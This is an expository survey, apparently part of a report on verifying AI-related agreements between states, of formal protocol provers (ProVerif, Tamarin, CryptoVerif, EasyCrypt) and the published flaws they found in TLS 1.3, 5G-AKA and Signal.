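### Upgrading a symbolic proof

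One way to get a computational security proof is to prove the protocol secure in ProVerif and then apply a computational soundness result, a general theorem that turns the ProVerif result into a computational one. Blanchet (2012) calls this the indirect approach in *Mechanizing Game-Based Proofs of Security Protocols*.

Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway proved the first, which covers an attacker who only listens. Cortier, Kremer and Warinschi (2010) explain how it works in *A Survey of Symbolic Methods in Computational Analysis of Cryptographic Systems*. Messages are built from keys, bits, pairs and encryptions. Two messages are symbolically equivalent if they differ at most in the names of their keys once every ciphertext that the listener can't open is replaced with a blank box. If two messages are equivalent, the theorem guarantees, under certain conditions, that any efficient listener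 has only a negligible advantage in telling the real bit strings apart.

Suppose the inspecting state encrypts its verdict, either "pass" or "inconclusive". In the symbolic model, both ciphertexts become a blank box, so they are equivalent. But the original theorem assumes encryption that hides message length. Ordinary encryption may reveal it, and "inconclusive" is three times as long as "pass". Cortier and colleagues note that the framework can be refined to work with more standard encryption, though a symbolic model would then have to treat messages of different lengths as different.

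Another condition excludes key cycles, in which a key encrypts itself, directly or through other keys. Cortier and colleagues show why with an artificial scheme, made by changing any secure encryption scheme so that it outputs its key unencrypted when used to encrypt that key. The new scheme still meets the usual definition of security, because an attacker who doesn't know the key has almost no chance of asking for its encryption. But a protocol that sends a key encrypted under itself would reveal the key, while the symbolic model would treat the message as unreadable.

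Attackers who interfere with messages are harder to handle. The usual method is to show that, with overwhelming probability, everything a computational attacker does corresponds to some symbolic trace. Researchers have done this for public-key encryption, signatures and some uses of hash functions. *A Composable Cryptographic Library* (2008), by Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, presents an idealised library of cryptographic operations and proves a real implementation of it secure under arbitrary active attacks. But the survey lists impossibility results for extending this library to exclusive-or and hash functions, which matters for the example design because its log would normally rely on hashes.

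Even a soundness theorem that covered every primitive in the design might not help the inspecting state choose a challenge length. Many of these theorems are asymptotic, meaning they show that the attacker's advantage shrinks towards zero as keys and challenges get longer, but not whether a 64-bit challenge is long enough.

### How CryptoVerif finds the games

The alternative is to prove the bound directly, which CryptoVerif does by building a chain of games, often with little help from the user. The user supplies the protocol as the first game, the claim to prove, and the security assumptions on the primitives (Blanchet 2023, *CryptoVerif*). CryptoVerif's library already includes many of these assumptions. The user also declares the type of each piece of data. For example, Proof Ladders, a tutorial project that models the same protocols in several provers, labels a type as "large", which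 means that two random values of that type have only a negligible chance of being equal.

Each assumption takes the form *L* ≈*p* *R*, where *L* and *R* are small games that an attacker can tell apart with probability at most *p*. For signatures, *L* verifies a signature as usual, while *R* also checks that the message is among those signed with the key. When CryptoVerif finds the computations of *L* inside a larger game, it can replace them with those of *R* and add *p* to the bound. In the proof of version B, this replacement turns Game 1 into Game 2.

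In a handwritten proof, a cryptographer would add the list of signed messages at this point and explain how the challenger maintains it. CryptoVerif already stores every variable's value from each run in an array, so it can search that array instead. This avoids many steps that are obvious to a person but hard to automate.

CryptoVerif chooses its next step using a strategy based on advice. It tries to apply an assumption, and if the game isn't in the right form, the failed attempt produces suggested changes, which CryptoVerif makes before trying again. It repeats this until the claim is evident from the form of the game. It then outputs a formula for the attacker's chance of success in terms of the number of runs and the probability of breaking each primitive. To show that two systems are indistinguishable, it can also transform both until they reach the same game, as Lipp (2023) describes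 in *CryptoVerif*.

CryptoVerif often needs no guidance for simple protocols. For harder ones, the user can name the assumption to apply, the key to apply it to, and a few cases to consider separately. Bad guidance may waste time, but it can't make CryptoVerif accept a false claim unless CryptoVerif has a bug. The assumptions are a weaker point, because users have to write their definitions in a special form that suits the automation, which makes them hard to read. Proof Ladders leaves out CryptoVerif's definition of unforgeable signatures for this reason.

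CryptoVerif doesn't look for attacks, so when a proof fails, the user gets no trace showing what went wrong. The claim may still be true, as *Computational Security Analysis of the UMTS and LTE Authentication and Key Agreement* (2012) points out. Large protocols also cause trouble because the games grow too fast. Blanchet attributes this to a transformation that copies the rest of the protocol into each branch of a test. If both branches continue every time, ten tests in a row produce about a thousand copies. CryptoVerif also can't handle proofs that manipulate the attacker's code, such as those that rewind the attacker and run it again with different answers.

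### How EasyCrypt checks a proof

With EasyCrypt, the user writes the games and guides the proof, and the software checks every step. *CV2EC* (Blanchet, Boutry and colleagues, 2024) describes EasyCrypt's games as short programs with assignments, loops, procedure calls and random choices. The attacker is a module, a collection of procedures whose code is unknown. The user specifies only which procedures it provides and which of the game's procedures it may call. A typical theorem bounds the success probability of every module that fits this specification.

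The theorem must also state which parts of memory the attacker can't read. Otherwise "every module" would include one that copies the signing key out of the game's variables, and the theorem would be false.

Most steps compare two programs using probabilistic relational Hoare logic. Ordinary Hoare logic proves statements about one program, such as "if *x* is positive before it runs, *y* is positive afterwards". The relational version covers two programs, with statements such as "if their memories agree beforehand, their outputs agree afterwards". To handle random choices, the user matches each value that one program might draw with an equally likely value for the other.

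For example, suppose one game outputs a random string *s* of the same length as a message *m*. The other draws a random string *r* of that length and outputs *m* ⊕ *r*, the exclusive-or of the two. We can pair each draw *s* in the first game with the draw *r* = *m* ⊕ *s* in the second, which then outputs *m* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *s* = *s*. The outputs agree in every pair, and each string is equally likely to be drawn, so no attacker can tell the games apart.

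Games 0 and 1 of version B run identically until a challenge repeats. EasyCrypt also lets the user prove that two such games agree unless a bad event happens, here a repeated challenge, and then bound the probability of that event. Barbosa and colleagues mention that EasyCrypt has a separate logic for bounding such probabilities, such as that of a collision. Automated solvers handle much of the routine logic, so the user can concentrate on choosing the games and explaining why they match.

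EasyCrypt's theorems usually name the reduction explicitly, so a reader has to check that the reduction is efficient. One that tried every signing key would always forge a signature, so the theorem would be true but worthless. Blanchet and colleagues consider this check easy in most cases, since the typical reduction only keeps a log or a counter and does a few fast operations. EasyCrypt also has a logic for proving running times, but in 2024 they found it hard to use.

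### From one key to many

CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt have complementary strengths. CryptoVerif handles the many cases of a protocol well, but it does not prove the assumptions it uses, and these often differ from the ones cryptographers have studied. It often needs an assumption about many keys, while the standard assumption concerns one key. The *N*-chip reduction for version B connects these two kinds of assumption.

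Blanchet and colleagues wrote a translator, CV2EC, that turns CryptoVerif's assumptions into EasyCrypt games, so that users can prove them there from more standard assumptions. One of their case studies comes from the analysis of HPKE, a public-key encryption standard. Earlier researchers had proved on paper that if a certain scheme is secure for two users, it is secure for *n* users. Reproducing the proof in EasyCrypt exposed two errors. The earlier researchers had miscounted some of the attacker's queries by a factor of 2 and ignored the possibility that two users generate the same public key. The corrected bound has an extra term, *n*² times the probability of such a collision. The researchers acknowledged the errors and fixed their proof.

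The translation exposed a worse problem in the assumption CryptoVerif had been using. A misplaced annotation gave the attacker the random values used inside the algorithms, so no reasonable scheme could satisfy the assumption. A proof based on such an assumption guarantees nothing, even if a machine has checked it. The HPKE proof hadn't relied on the annotation, so removing it fixed the problem.

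The case studies took about 9,300 lines of EasyCrypt. Much of this was repetitive code to connect the translated games to simpler ones, and Blanchet and colleagues think a program could generate it. They haven't proved that the translator is correct, so anyone who relies on the combined result has to trust the translator as well as both provers.

### Comparing the four provers

Barbosa and colleagues compared the main tools in 2021, and their overall picture still holds in the later descriptions of CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt.

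| | Automation | What it can express | Size of protocol | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProVerif | High, but may report false attacks or not finish | Symbolic claims, limited algebra | Large real-world protocols | ProVerif |
| Tamarin | Good, but often needs helper lemmas | Symbolic claims, changing state, richer algebra | Large real-world protocols | Tamarin |
| CryptoVerif | Finds most steps, with guidance for hard cases | Probability bounds, using a fixed set of game transformations | Substantial protocols, until the games grow too large | CryptoVerif |
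| EasyCrypt | Low, with solvers for routine steps | Most arguments that cryptographers make on paper | Best for primitives and schemes; large protocols are tedious | EasyCrypt and its solvers |

Researchers have used CryptoVerif on TLS 1.3, Signal and the VPN protocol WireGuard, and EasyCrypt on the SHA-3 hash standard and Amazon's key management service. EasyCrypt therefore isn't limited to cryptographic primitives, but a person has to write every game in its proofs.

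None of the four has a small trusted code base. CryptoVerif grew from 29,800 lines of code in 2012 to more than 60,000 in 2023, and a bug in some parts of that code could make it accept a false proof. EasyCrypt originally offered more protection. In *Computer-Aided Security Proofs for the Working Cryptographer*, Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues describe how its first version compiled its results into proofs for CertiCrypt, a framework built on the general-purpose proof assistant Coq. Blanchet reports that EasyCrypt no longer produces Coq proofs. SSProve works inside Coq, now called Rocq, so a widely trusted checker verifies its proofs. This might suit a state that distrusts specialised tools, but users have to do more of the work by hand.

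In Squirrel, another prover, users reason about messages as terms, much as in Tamarin, but the rules of its logic are valid for computational attackers. It suits protocols with changing state, so it should work well for counters and logs. As of 2024, according to Blanchet and colleagues, its proofs held only for a number of sessions fixed independently of the key length, which is weaker than the usual guarantee.

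Stebila (2026), in *ProofFrog EasyCrypt*, presents ProofFrog, a newer tool meant to be easy to use. It checks introductory-level proofs by rewriting neighbouring games into a standard form. The user writes the reductions in a language that resembles C or Java. ProofFrog can express less than EasyCrypt, and its users have to trust its entire code base.

ProVerif and CryptoVerif share much of their input language, so an analyst can first search a model for attacks symbolically in ProVerif and then attempt the harder computational proof in CryptoVerif. The symbolic search is still useful even if the CryptoVerif proof succeeds. Proof Ladders notes that some symbolic models give the attacker powers that the usual computational model doesn't, such as choosing a hash function's outputs during the run, as long as no two inputs collide.

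## What did the provers find in TLS 1.3 and 5G authentication?

TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol behind https. When researchers broke earlier versions, software makers released a temporary fix, and a lasting one followed in an extension or the next version. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi call this an "attack-patch-attack cycle" in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate* and argue that it gave little assurance about any single version. The working group that began TLS 1.3 in 2014 instead invited researchers to analyse its drafts before it published the standard in 2018. The drafts changed so quickly that a proof could be out of date within months, but several analyses led directly to changes.

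### How TLS 1.3 sets up a connection

A browser (the client) and a website (the server) begin with a handshake, in which they agree on keys for the data that follows. TLS 1.3 offers several options:

- In a *full handshake*, each side sends a nonce and a Diffie–Hellman value. The server then sends its certificate, which links its name to a public key, and signs a hash of the messages so far. Each side also sends a Finished message, a checksum over the handshake that only someone with the right keys can compute.
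- In a *pre-shared key handshake*, the two sides start from a key they already have, usually from an earlier session, and can skip the certificates. If they add a new Diffie–Hellman exchange, the session stays secret even if somebody steals the pre-shared key later.
- *Early data* is data that the client encrypts with a pre-shared key and sends along with its first message. An attacker can replay it, because the server hasn't yet had a chance to send a nonce.
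- In *late client authentication*, the server asks for the client's certificate after the handshake, for example when a user opens a restricted page.

A connection can combine these options in many ways. It might start with a full handshake and resume twice with pre-shared keys before the server asks the client for a certificate. A proof that TLS 1.3 is secure has to cover all such combinations.

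### The attack on late client authentication

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled draft 10 in Tamarin. They proved that it met its main goals for any number of sessions and any combination of its handshakes. The working group also wanted late client authentication, which wasn't yet in the draft, so they added the proposed mechanism to their model and found an attack. Like Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, it begins when Alice chooses to connect to Charlie, who is dishonest:

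1. Alice opens a connection to Charlie, and Charlie opens one to Bob, an honest server. Alice and Charlie now have one pre-shared key, and Charlie and Bob have another.
2. Alice resumes her connection to Charlie. Charlie resumes his connection to Bob at the same time and copies the nonces from each handshake into the other. The Finished messages depend on the pre-shared keys, so they differ between the two connections, but Charlie knows both keys and can compute them himself.
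3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires client authentication. Bob asks for a certificate and a signature, and Charlie passes the request on to Alice. She signs a hash of the handshake messages, which leaves out the Finished messages and is therefore the same for both connections. Charlie forwards her signature to Bob, who takes him for Alice.

Alice's signature was genuine, but it lacked a binding to her connection with Charlie. A binding is a cryptographic link that makes two things usable only together. In draft 11, the client's signature also covers the Finished message, so the attack would work only if two connections with different keys produced the same Finished message.

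Someone had already suggested including the Finished message, but Cremers and colleagues report that the working group didn't realise this was strictly necessary, so it might have rejected the suggestion or later removed the message to simplify the protocol. Draft 10 without late authentication was secure in their model, and the flaw appeared only when they modelled resumption and late authentication together.

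### Draft 18 alongside an older version

Most servers that support TLS 1.3 also support older versions, often with the same certificate. Bhargavan and colleagues wanted to know whether weak cryptography in TLS 1.2 could endanger TLS 1.3 connections, so their ProVerif model drops the usual assumption that all primitives are perfect. The parties can choose strong or weak algorithms, and the weak ones fail completely. A weak hash function, for example, gives the same output for every input. Modeling weak algorithms this way usually makes the attacker stronger than any seen in practice, but attacks tend to improve over time.

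They began with TLS 1.2 and used ProVerif to check whether a client's message stays secret. ProVerif returned a counterexample in which the attacker had the server's private key. They added this case to the claim as an exception and ran ProVerif again, and the next counterexample used a weak Diffie–Hellman group. They continued until ProVerif proved the claim, which by then had five exceptions. Each exception corresponds to a known attack on badly configured servers, so server operators can also use the final claim as a list of what to avoid.

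ProVerif proved the main claims about draft 18 when TLS 1.3 ran alone. When the same clients and servers could also use TLS 1.2, it found two attacks on TLS 1.3 connections. In the first, a server still accepts an old form of RSA encryption in TLS 1.2, which lets an attacker forge the server's signatures in TLS 1.3. In the second, a client or server accepts signatures with a weak hash function in TLS 1.2, which also allows forgeries in TLS 1.3. Both match cross-protocol attacks that researchers had already described. The designers of TLS 1.3 had removed the weak options from that version, and the claims hold again once operators also disable them in TLS 1.2.

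ProVerif also found two flaws in how earlier drafts handled early data. Both let a dishonest server forward a client's signed early data to an honest server, which would accept it as intended for itself. One of the flaws also affected QUIC, a Google protocol that influenced TLS 1.3. Several earlier security analyses of QUIC had missed it because they didn't cover client authentication and so included no claim that the attack would violate. The working group added countermeasures in drafts 7 and 13, and later removed client certificates from early data.

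Bhargavan and colleagues used CryptoVerif to produce the first machine-checked computational proof for TLS 1.3. To keep the work manageable, they left out TLS 1.2, split the protocol into three pieces, proved each separately, and joined the proofs by hand. TLS 1.3 uses the same function to derive keys from different kinds of data, so they had to assume that a Diffie–Hellman value never has the same bits as certain labelled strings. This assumption has no symbolic counterpart, because in ProVerif the two are different terms and can't be equal. In draft 18 they had different lengths, so the protocol was safe, but a future choice of group might have changed that. Others noticed the same problem independently, and the working group changed draft 19 so that the proof would no longer need the assumption.

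Neither proof covers mistakes in software, so Bhargavan and colleagues also wrote RefTLS, a working implementation of TLS 1.0 to 1.3 in a typed version of JavaScript. Its protocol logic is in a single module, which a translator turns into a ProVerif model. ProVerif therefore checks a model derived from the code that runs, rather than a separately written one that might differ from it. An error outside that module could still make the software insecure.

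### Draft 21 in a single model

*A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, puts all the handshake modes of draft 21 into one Tamarin model. Each lemma proved in that model covers every interaction between the modes, so nobody has to prove separately that the parts fit together. This avoids the mistakes that can arise when people join the pieces of a proof by hand. The model is detailed, with up to 21 rules for a basic handshake alone.

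Compromise rules let the attacker obtain signing keys, pre-shared keys and the secret values in Diffie–Hellman exchanges. TLS can't stay secure if all of these are compromised at once, so each lemma lists the compromises it excludes. For example, the lemma on session key secrecy assumes that the attacker didn't have the other party's signing key before the session began. If the attacker steals it afterwards, the keys for that session remain secret. The specification lists eight security goals for the handshake, and Cremers and colleagues modelled six. They left out identity protection and didn't fully cover downgrade attacks, in which an attacker pushes two parties into using an older version of the protocol or weaker algorithms.

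Cremers and colleagues found that TLS 1.3 met the goals they modelled, with one qualification about authentication. When a server asks for a client's certificate, it may reject the certificate and carry on without telling the client, so the client can't tell whether the server regards it as authenticated. They found this by giving each party a variable that records whether it believes that both sides have proved their identity or only the server has. The client and the server can end up with different values.

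In their example, a server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client sends its certificate, the server silently rejects it, and the client goes on to send sensitive data, which ends up in the log. This doesn't violate any goal in the specification. The working group decided not to change this behavior, so an application that needs confirmation that the server accepted the certificate has to arrange it itself. In the example verification design, an inspector's machine that silently rejected a chip's certificate could cause the same misunderstanding, and the two states might later disagree about which evidence counted.

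The modelling took about three months, most of which went into writing helper lemmas that Tamarin could prove automatically. With these in place, proving everything took about a week of work. The model needed more than 10 GB of memory just to load and could use 100 GB during a proof, and one automatically generated proof was almost a million lines long. Cremers and colleagues also published a copy of the specification with notes beside the text explaining how they modelled each part and what they left out. Readers can use these notes to check what the model covers without knowing Tamarin.

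### A flaw that the early proofs missed

In 2019, after the TLS 1.3 standard was final, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on it that they called Selfie. The attack involves pre-shared keys that two parties agree on outside TLS, for example when an engineer installs the same key on two machines.

Suppose Alice and Bob are two such machines, and each can act as client or server. Alice tries to connect to Bob, but a network attacker sends her messages back to her. Acting as a server, Alice receives a valid handshake under the key she shares with Bob and answers it. The attacker returns this answer to her too, and she accepts it as Bob's. She now has a secure connection to herself. The attacker can't read what she sends, but Bob doesn't receive it. If Alice sends Bob a backup and then deletes the original, the data may be lost.

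Bhargavan and colleagues couldn't have found this attack, because they modelled only pre-shared keys that came from earlier TLS sessions, though they expected similar arguments to apply to keys from outside TLS. A key from an earlier session already has an assigned client and server, but two machines that share a key installed from outside TLS may each act as both. A prover can find the attack only if the model allows one party to use the same key as client and as server.

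The draft 21 model included keys agreed outside TLS, and Tamarin still proved authentication, so something in the model or its lemmas must have ruled out a party that talks to itself. Designers who know about the flaw can easily avoid it by binding the key to the names and roles of the two parties, or by using a separate key for each direction. Equipment at an inspected site could well rely on installed keys, so a model of the example design should allow a party to talk to itself.

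Researchers have continued to extend the TLS models. In 2022, Bhargavan, Cheval and Wood used ProVerif to study an extension that hides which website a user is visiting. That year, Celi and colleagues also adapted the draft 21 model to a variant of TLS that authenticates the parties with key encapsulation instead of signatures. In 2025, Bhargavan and others presented a TLS implementation written in the programming language Rust and used ProVerif for part of its security analysis. Other recent models combine TLS with attestation. The TLS working group now has a standing panel to advise on which changes need formal analysis.

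### How a phone joins a 5G network

5G authentication involves a subscriber with a phone and SIM card, a home network, which is the company that issued the card, and a serving network, which runs the nearby antennas. When a subscriber travels abroad, the serving network usually belongs to another company. The SIM card and the home network share a long-term key. 3GPP, the body that develops mobile telephone standards, specified a protocol called 5G-AKA to let the subscriber and the two networks authenticate each other:

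1. The phone encrypts the subscriber's permanent identity for the home network and sends it to the serving network. The serving network adds its own name and passes the message on.
2. The home network creates a random challenge, a token that shows the challenge is genuine and new, a hash of the expected answer, and a session key. It sends all of these to the serving network.
3. The serving network sends the challenge and the token to the phone. The phone checks the token, then uses the long-term key to compute the answer and the same session key.
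4. The serving network compares a hash of the phone's answer with the hash it already has. It then forwards the answer to the home network, which confirms that authentication succeeded.

The home network withholds the expected answer itself from the serving network, because a dishonest serving network could otherwise claim that an absent subscriber was present. The token contains a counter, which both the SIM card and the home network keep, so that the phone can reject old challenges. 3G's designers added the counter because SIM cards at the time couldn't generate good random numbers.

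### What the 5G standard promised and delivered

In *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), Basin, Radomirović and colleagues used Tamarin to check the version of 5G-AKA that 3GPP published in June 2018. The standard describes its goals informally in four documents totaling 722 pages, so they first had to translate these descriptions into Lowe's hierarchy. For example, the standard requires the serving network to authenticate the subscriber's identity, which they interpreted as weak agreement.

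Basin and colleagues found gaps through this exercise before they ran the prover. The protocol is meant to give the phone and the serving network a shared session key, but the standard didn't require the two to agree on that key. Its authentication goals also didn't ensure that the home network learns where a subscriber is now, because they would be satisfied if she had used the named serving network at some time in the past. The team added injective agreement on the session key as a goal, which covers both problems.

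They then looked for the weakest assumptions under which each goal holds. They proved each goal under a set of assumptions, such as that nobody has stolen the long-term key, and then showed that removing any one of them allowed an attack. This took 124 lemmas. The counters and exclusive-or operations were hard for Tamarin, so Basin and colleagues spent several person-months writing about 1,000 lines of Python to guide its search. After that, Tamarin could produce all the proofs and attacks in about five hours, so checking a new draft would take much less work.

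Some goals failed even when every participant was honest and nobody had stolen a key. The serving network receives the session key in step 2, but in the final version of the standard it doesn't learn the subscriber's permanent identity until step 4. The channel between the two networks is encrypted and authenticated, but the standard didn't require it to keep messages from different sessions apart. If two sessions run at once, the serving network may combine the key from one with the identity from the other. An attacker could use this to have his calls charged to somebody else.

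3GPP had introduced this flaw only three months earlier, in version 0.8.0. Until then, the home network had sent the identity and the session key together. Basin and colleagues believe 3GPP made the change to protect privacy, so that the home network would reveal a subscriber's identity only after she had shown that she was present.

They proposed two fixes. The home network could repeat the encrypted identity from step 1 in its last message, so that the serving network can match that message to the right session. Alternatively, the standard could explicitly require a channel that binds each message to its session. Operators may need such a channel anyway for reliability, but the standard didn't mention it. The table gives Basin and colleagues' main results for the session key. "Core channel" means the channel between the two networks, and "key confirmation" means that the phone and the serving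 network have successfully used the key with each other.

| Claim | Result in the published standard | Minimal assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The home network can rely on agreement with the subscriber | Holds | Long-term key is secret |
| The subscriber can rely on agreement with the home network | Holds | Long-term key is secret; key confirmation |
| The serving network can rely on agreement with the subscriber | Fails | With a binding channel: long-term key is secret; core channel is secure |
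| The subscriber can rely on agreement with the serving network | Fails | With a binding channel: long-term key is secret; core channel is secure; key confirmation |
| The session key is secret | Holds | Long-term key is secret; core channel is secure |
| Old session keys stay secret if someone steals the long-term key | Fails | None suffice |

Without key confirmation, an attacker can pose as a serving network, although he doesn't learn the session key. The standard left confirmation to whatever procedure the phone runs next, so the security of 5G-AKA depended on every procedure that might follow it, including ones nobody had designed yet. Basin and colleagues suggested including the serving network's name in the part of the token that the home network authenticates, and proved that the phone would then not need key confirmation.

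The results on privacy were mixed. 5G phones encrypt the subscriber's permanent identity, and Tamarin showed that it stays secret even from an attacker with a fake base station. This defeats a common method of tracking people on older networks. But a phone that rejects a challenge reports why, and an active attacker can use the reason to recognise a phone he has observed before. Researchers had described a variant of this weakness in 3G in 2012. The 5G standard required protection only against attackers who only listen, so the protocol met its stated goal. To protect subscribers against active attackers as well, 3GPP would have to hide the reason for the rejection and make other changes, which Basin and colleagues expected to be substantial.

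### The race inside the home network

In the 5G standard, the home network has two components. An authentication server communicates with the serving network, and a credential store, often in specially protected hardware, holds the long-term keys. Basin and colleagues treated the two components as one party, as researchers had done for earlier generations of the protocol. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, in *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA*, modelled them separately, using version 0.7.0 of the standard.

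To get a challenge for a subscriber, the authentication server sends a request to the credential store. The store's reply contains the challenge and the key material but no subscriber identity or session number. If the server is waiting for two replies at once, the protocol gives it no way to match each reply to its request.

Suppose the server is handling one session in Alice's name and another for Charlie, who has his own SIM card. If it assigns Charlie's reply to Alice's session, both networks will treat the resulting session key as Alice's, although Charlie's card can compute it. Charlie can then use the network as Alice, and she may have to pay for it. He can't read Alice's real traffic or be sure that the mix-up will occur. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild acknowledge that a real network might have other safeguards. They had no 5G implementations to test, but they argue that a company could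 follow the standard correctly and still build a vulnerable system.

In their fix, the authentication server includes a new random value in each request, and the credential store repeats it in its reply. The serving network and the authentication server do the same with each other. If the phone instead chose one random value for every component to copy into its messages, this would prevent accidental mix-ups, but an attacker could cause the confusion deliberately by using the same value in two sessions. Putting the subscriber's identity in every message wouldn't be enough either, since two sessions of the same subscriber could still be confused. Tamarin proved all nine properties they had derived from the standard once the protocol included their fix and the serving network's name was added to the authenticated part of the token.

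Cremers and Dehnel-Wild also used compromise rules to test what an attacker could do with access to the channels assumed to be secure. Even with their first fix, an attacker with read-only access to one of these channels could break most of the claims and impersonate a network to a phone. They point out that a company that let the police intercept calls by reading such a channel would also give the police this ability. An agreement on AI verification could have a similar problem if it let a third party monitor the inspectors' internal messages.

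Some members of 3GPP's security group replied that vendors could add their own safeguards and that the standard didn't have to guarantee security. The full group later accepted that the race could occur. In April 2018, it asked another 3GPP group whether existing specifications prevented the race, and attached a telephone company's change request, which was based on the proposed fix. According to Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, an implementation that correctly followed version 15.1.0, published that June, could still be insecure.

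They also note that Tsay and Mjølsnes reported a very similar attack on 3G and 4G in 2012, at the boundary between the serving and home networks. None of 3GPP's replies mentioned the 2012 attack.

### What each 5G model left out

The two teams used the same prover on the same protocol at about the same time, and each found a serious flaw that the other's model couldn't show. Basin and colleagues modeled the home network as a single party, so there were no messages between its components to confuse. The prover therefore couldn't have found the other team's race condition in that model, however long it searched. The fix Basin and colleagues proposed was for a different channel and wouldn't have prevented the race.

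Cremers and Dehnel-Wild modelled a version of the standard in which the home network still sent the subscriber's identity together with the session key, so their model didn't contain the flaw that 3GPP introduced in version 0.8.0. Because they also left out the procedure for correcting an out-of-step counter and concentrated on secrecy and authentication, they didn't cover how error messages reveal a phone's identity.

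A single model with all these details would have been better, but Cremers and Dehnel-Wild considered it infeasible with the tools they had. People who model large protocols therefore have to choose which details to keep, and that choice determines which attacks a prover can find. In the example design, the inspecting state would probably use one machine to receive evidence, another to store the chips' registered keys, and a third to choose which training segments to re-run. If the model treats all three as one party, a prover can't discover that one machine has matched another's reply to the wrong chip. Both 5G flaws arose where two components handled several sessions at once over a channel that everyone regarded as secure, so modellers should probably keep components separate wherever this happens, even if they belong to the same organisation.

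## What did they find in Signal?

Signal is a messaging app whose protocol also protects conversations in WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, so billions of people depend on it. A Signal conversation can go on for years, with phones switched off for days and messages arriving late or out of order. Each phone has to keep secret keys throughout, and somebody may steal the phone or copy its memory. Much of the research on Signal is therefore about what an attacker can read if he gets some of the keys partway through a conversation.

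### Handshake, ratchet and session handling

The protocol has three layers. The first is a handshake that lets Alice write to Bob while his phone is off. Bob uploads public keys to Signal's server in advance: a long-term identity key, a signed pre-key that he replaces every week or so, and a supply of one-time pre-keys, each meant for a single session. Alice downloads a set of these, makes a temporary key pair, and combines her keys with Bob's in three Diffie–Hellman exchanges, or four if the server still has a one-time pre-key. She then hashes the results into one shared secret.

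This handshake is called X3DH. In 2023 Signal introduced a successor, PQXDH, which adds a secret from Kyber, a key encapsulation scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. An attacker who records messages today and gets a quantum computer in twenty years would still have to break Kyber.

The Double Ratchet starts from the shared secret and changes keys with every message. Its two basic steps use a key derivation function (KDF), which nobody can run backwards:

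```
next chain key, message key   =  KDF(chain key)
next root key, new chain key  =  KDF(root key, g^xy)
```

The phone takes the first step for every message, encrypting it with the message key and deleting the old chain key. It takes the second step when the conversation changes direction. Alice and Bob send new Diffie–Hellman values along with their messages, so each reply mixes a new shared value *g^xy* into the root key. If message 5 arrives before messages 3 and 4, the phone computes the two skipped keys and stores them until those messages arrive.

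Sesame, the third layer, manages devices and sessions. Two phones can end up with several sessions between them, for example if both users start a conversation at the same moment or one of them restores an old backup. When a message arrives, the phone tries its sessions until one decrypts it.

### Forward secrecy and recovery

Forward secrecy means that someone who steals Bob's keys today can't use them to read yesterday's messages. The first step above provides it, because a thief who has the current chain key can't compute earlier ones. In the example design, the declaring state would want this for the evidence it sends, so that a break-in at the inspectors' office next year doesn't expose this year's files.

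Recovery after compromise, or post-compromise security, protects later messages. After a theft, Alice and Bob lock the thief out by exchanging new Diffie–Hellman values without his interference. The first step can't do this, because anyone with a chain key can compute all the later keys in that chain. If Alice sends ten messages in a row without a reply, a thief who copied her keys before the first one can read all ten.

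### The 2017 study

In *Automated Verification for Secure Messaging Protocols and their Implementations* (2017), Kobeissi, Bhargavan and Blanchet studied a variant of Signal in Cryptocat, a messaging program that one of them developed. They wrote the protocol in a restricted form of JavaScript, which a compiler turns into a ProVerif model, much as with RefTLS. They hadn't proved that the compiler is correct, so a proof about the model didn't strictly apply to the code.

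ProVerif verified secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and a form of recovery for a conversation with two secret messages. Even at this size, one authentication check took more than 29 hours. CryptoVerif could handle only a single message before its games grew too large, so the computational proof doesn't cover the ratchet. This proof also required a change to the protocol. Signal uses the same identity key for signatures and for Diffie–Hellman, and the standard assumptions don't cover a key used for both, so Kobeissi and colleagues gave each user two keys. They note that a symbolic analysis doesn't reveal this problem.

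ProVerif found two previously unreported weaknesses. If Alice's handshake doesn't use a one-time pre-key, Bob contributes nothing new to it, so a network attacker can replay her first message and Bob will accept it twice. The proposed fix is for Bob to keep a record that lets him recognise a repeat, and CryptoVerif proved that this works. The second weakness is that someone who steals both Bob's long-term key and his signed pre-key can write to him in Alice's name, though the long-term key alone wouldn't be enough.

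The form of recovery in this study was also weak. Cheval and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that it covers only an attacker who stays passive from the theft until the message in question. The Double Ratchet should need just one undisturbed exchange to recover, after which the attacker may interfere freely.

### What the provers found in PQXDH

Signal's developers took part in the next study, *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (2023). Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues modelled the new handshake in ProVerif and CryptoVerif within a month of Signal publishing it. They found no serious flaw in the design, but the specification did not rule out several.

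One problem concerns how the protocol encodes keys as bits. Bob signs his Diffie–Hellman pre-key and his Kyber key with the same identity key, and the server passes both to Alice. If one kind of encoded key could be mistaken for the other, a dishonest server could give Alice the Diffie–Hellman key in place of the Kyber key. The signature would be valid, so Alice would run the Kyber encapsulation on the Diffie–Hellman key, probably producing a secret that the attacker can guess. The opposite swap would weaken three of the four Diffie–Hellman exchanges, so adding Kyber could have made the handshake less secure than X3DH.

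ProVerif found these attacks because the modellers had let the two encodings overlap. In CryptoVerif, they couldn't complete the proof until they assumed that the encodings never overlap. Cryspen (2024), the company where two of the researchers worked, calls the swap typical of cross-protocol attacks between old and new versions of a protocol. Signal's app was safe from the swap because its two kinds of key differ in length and each begins with a byte that identifies the algorithm.

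Another weakness arises because the standard security definition for key encapsulation doesn't require a scheme to tie each shared secret to one public key. With some schemes, an attacker who has stolen one of Bob's private keys could therefore make Bob use a different, unstolen key to compute a secret the attacker knows. Bob could still be exposed after deleting the stolen key. Kyber prevents this by mixing the public key into the secret, but Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2024) point out that two other schemes, HQC and BIKE, do not. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol*, defines the missing binding property and proves that Kyber has it.

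Alice also couldn't tell whether she had received a one-time Kyber key, which Bob deletes after use, or a last-resort key, which he keeps longer. So she might expect stronger forward secrecy than she was getting.

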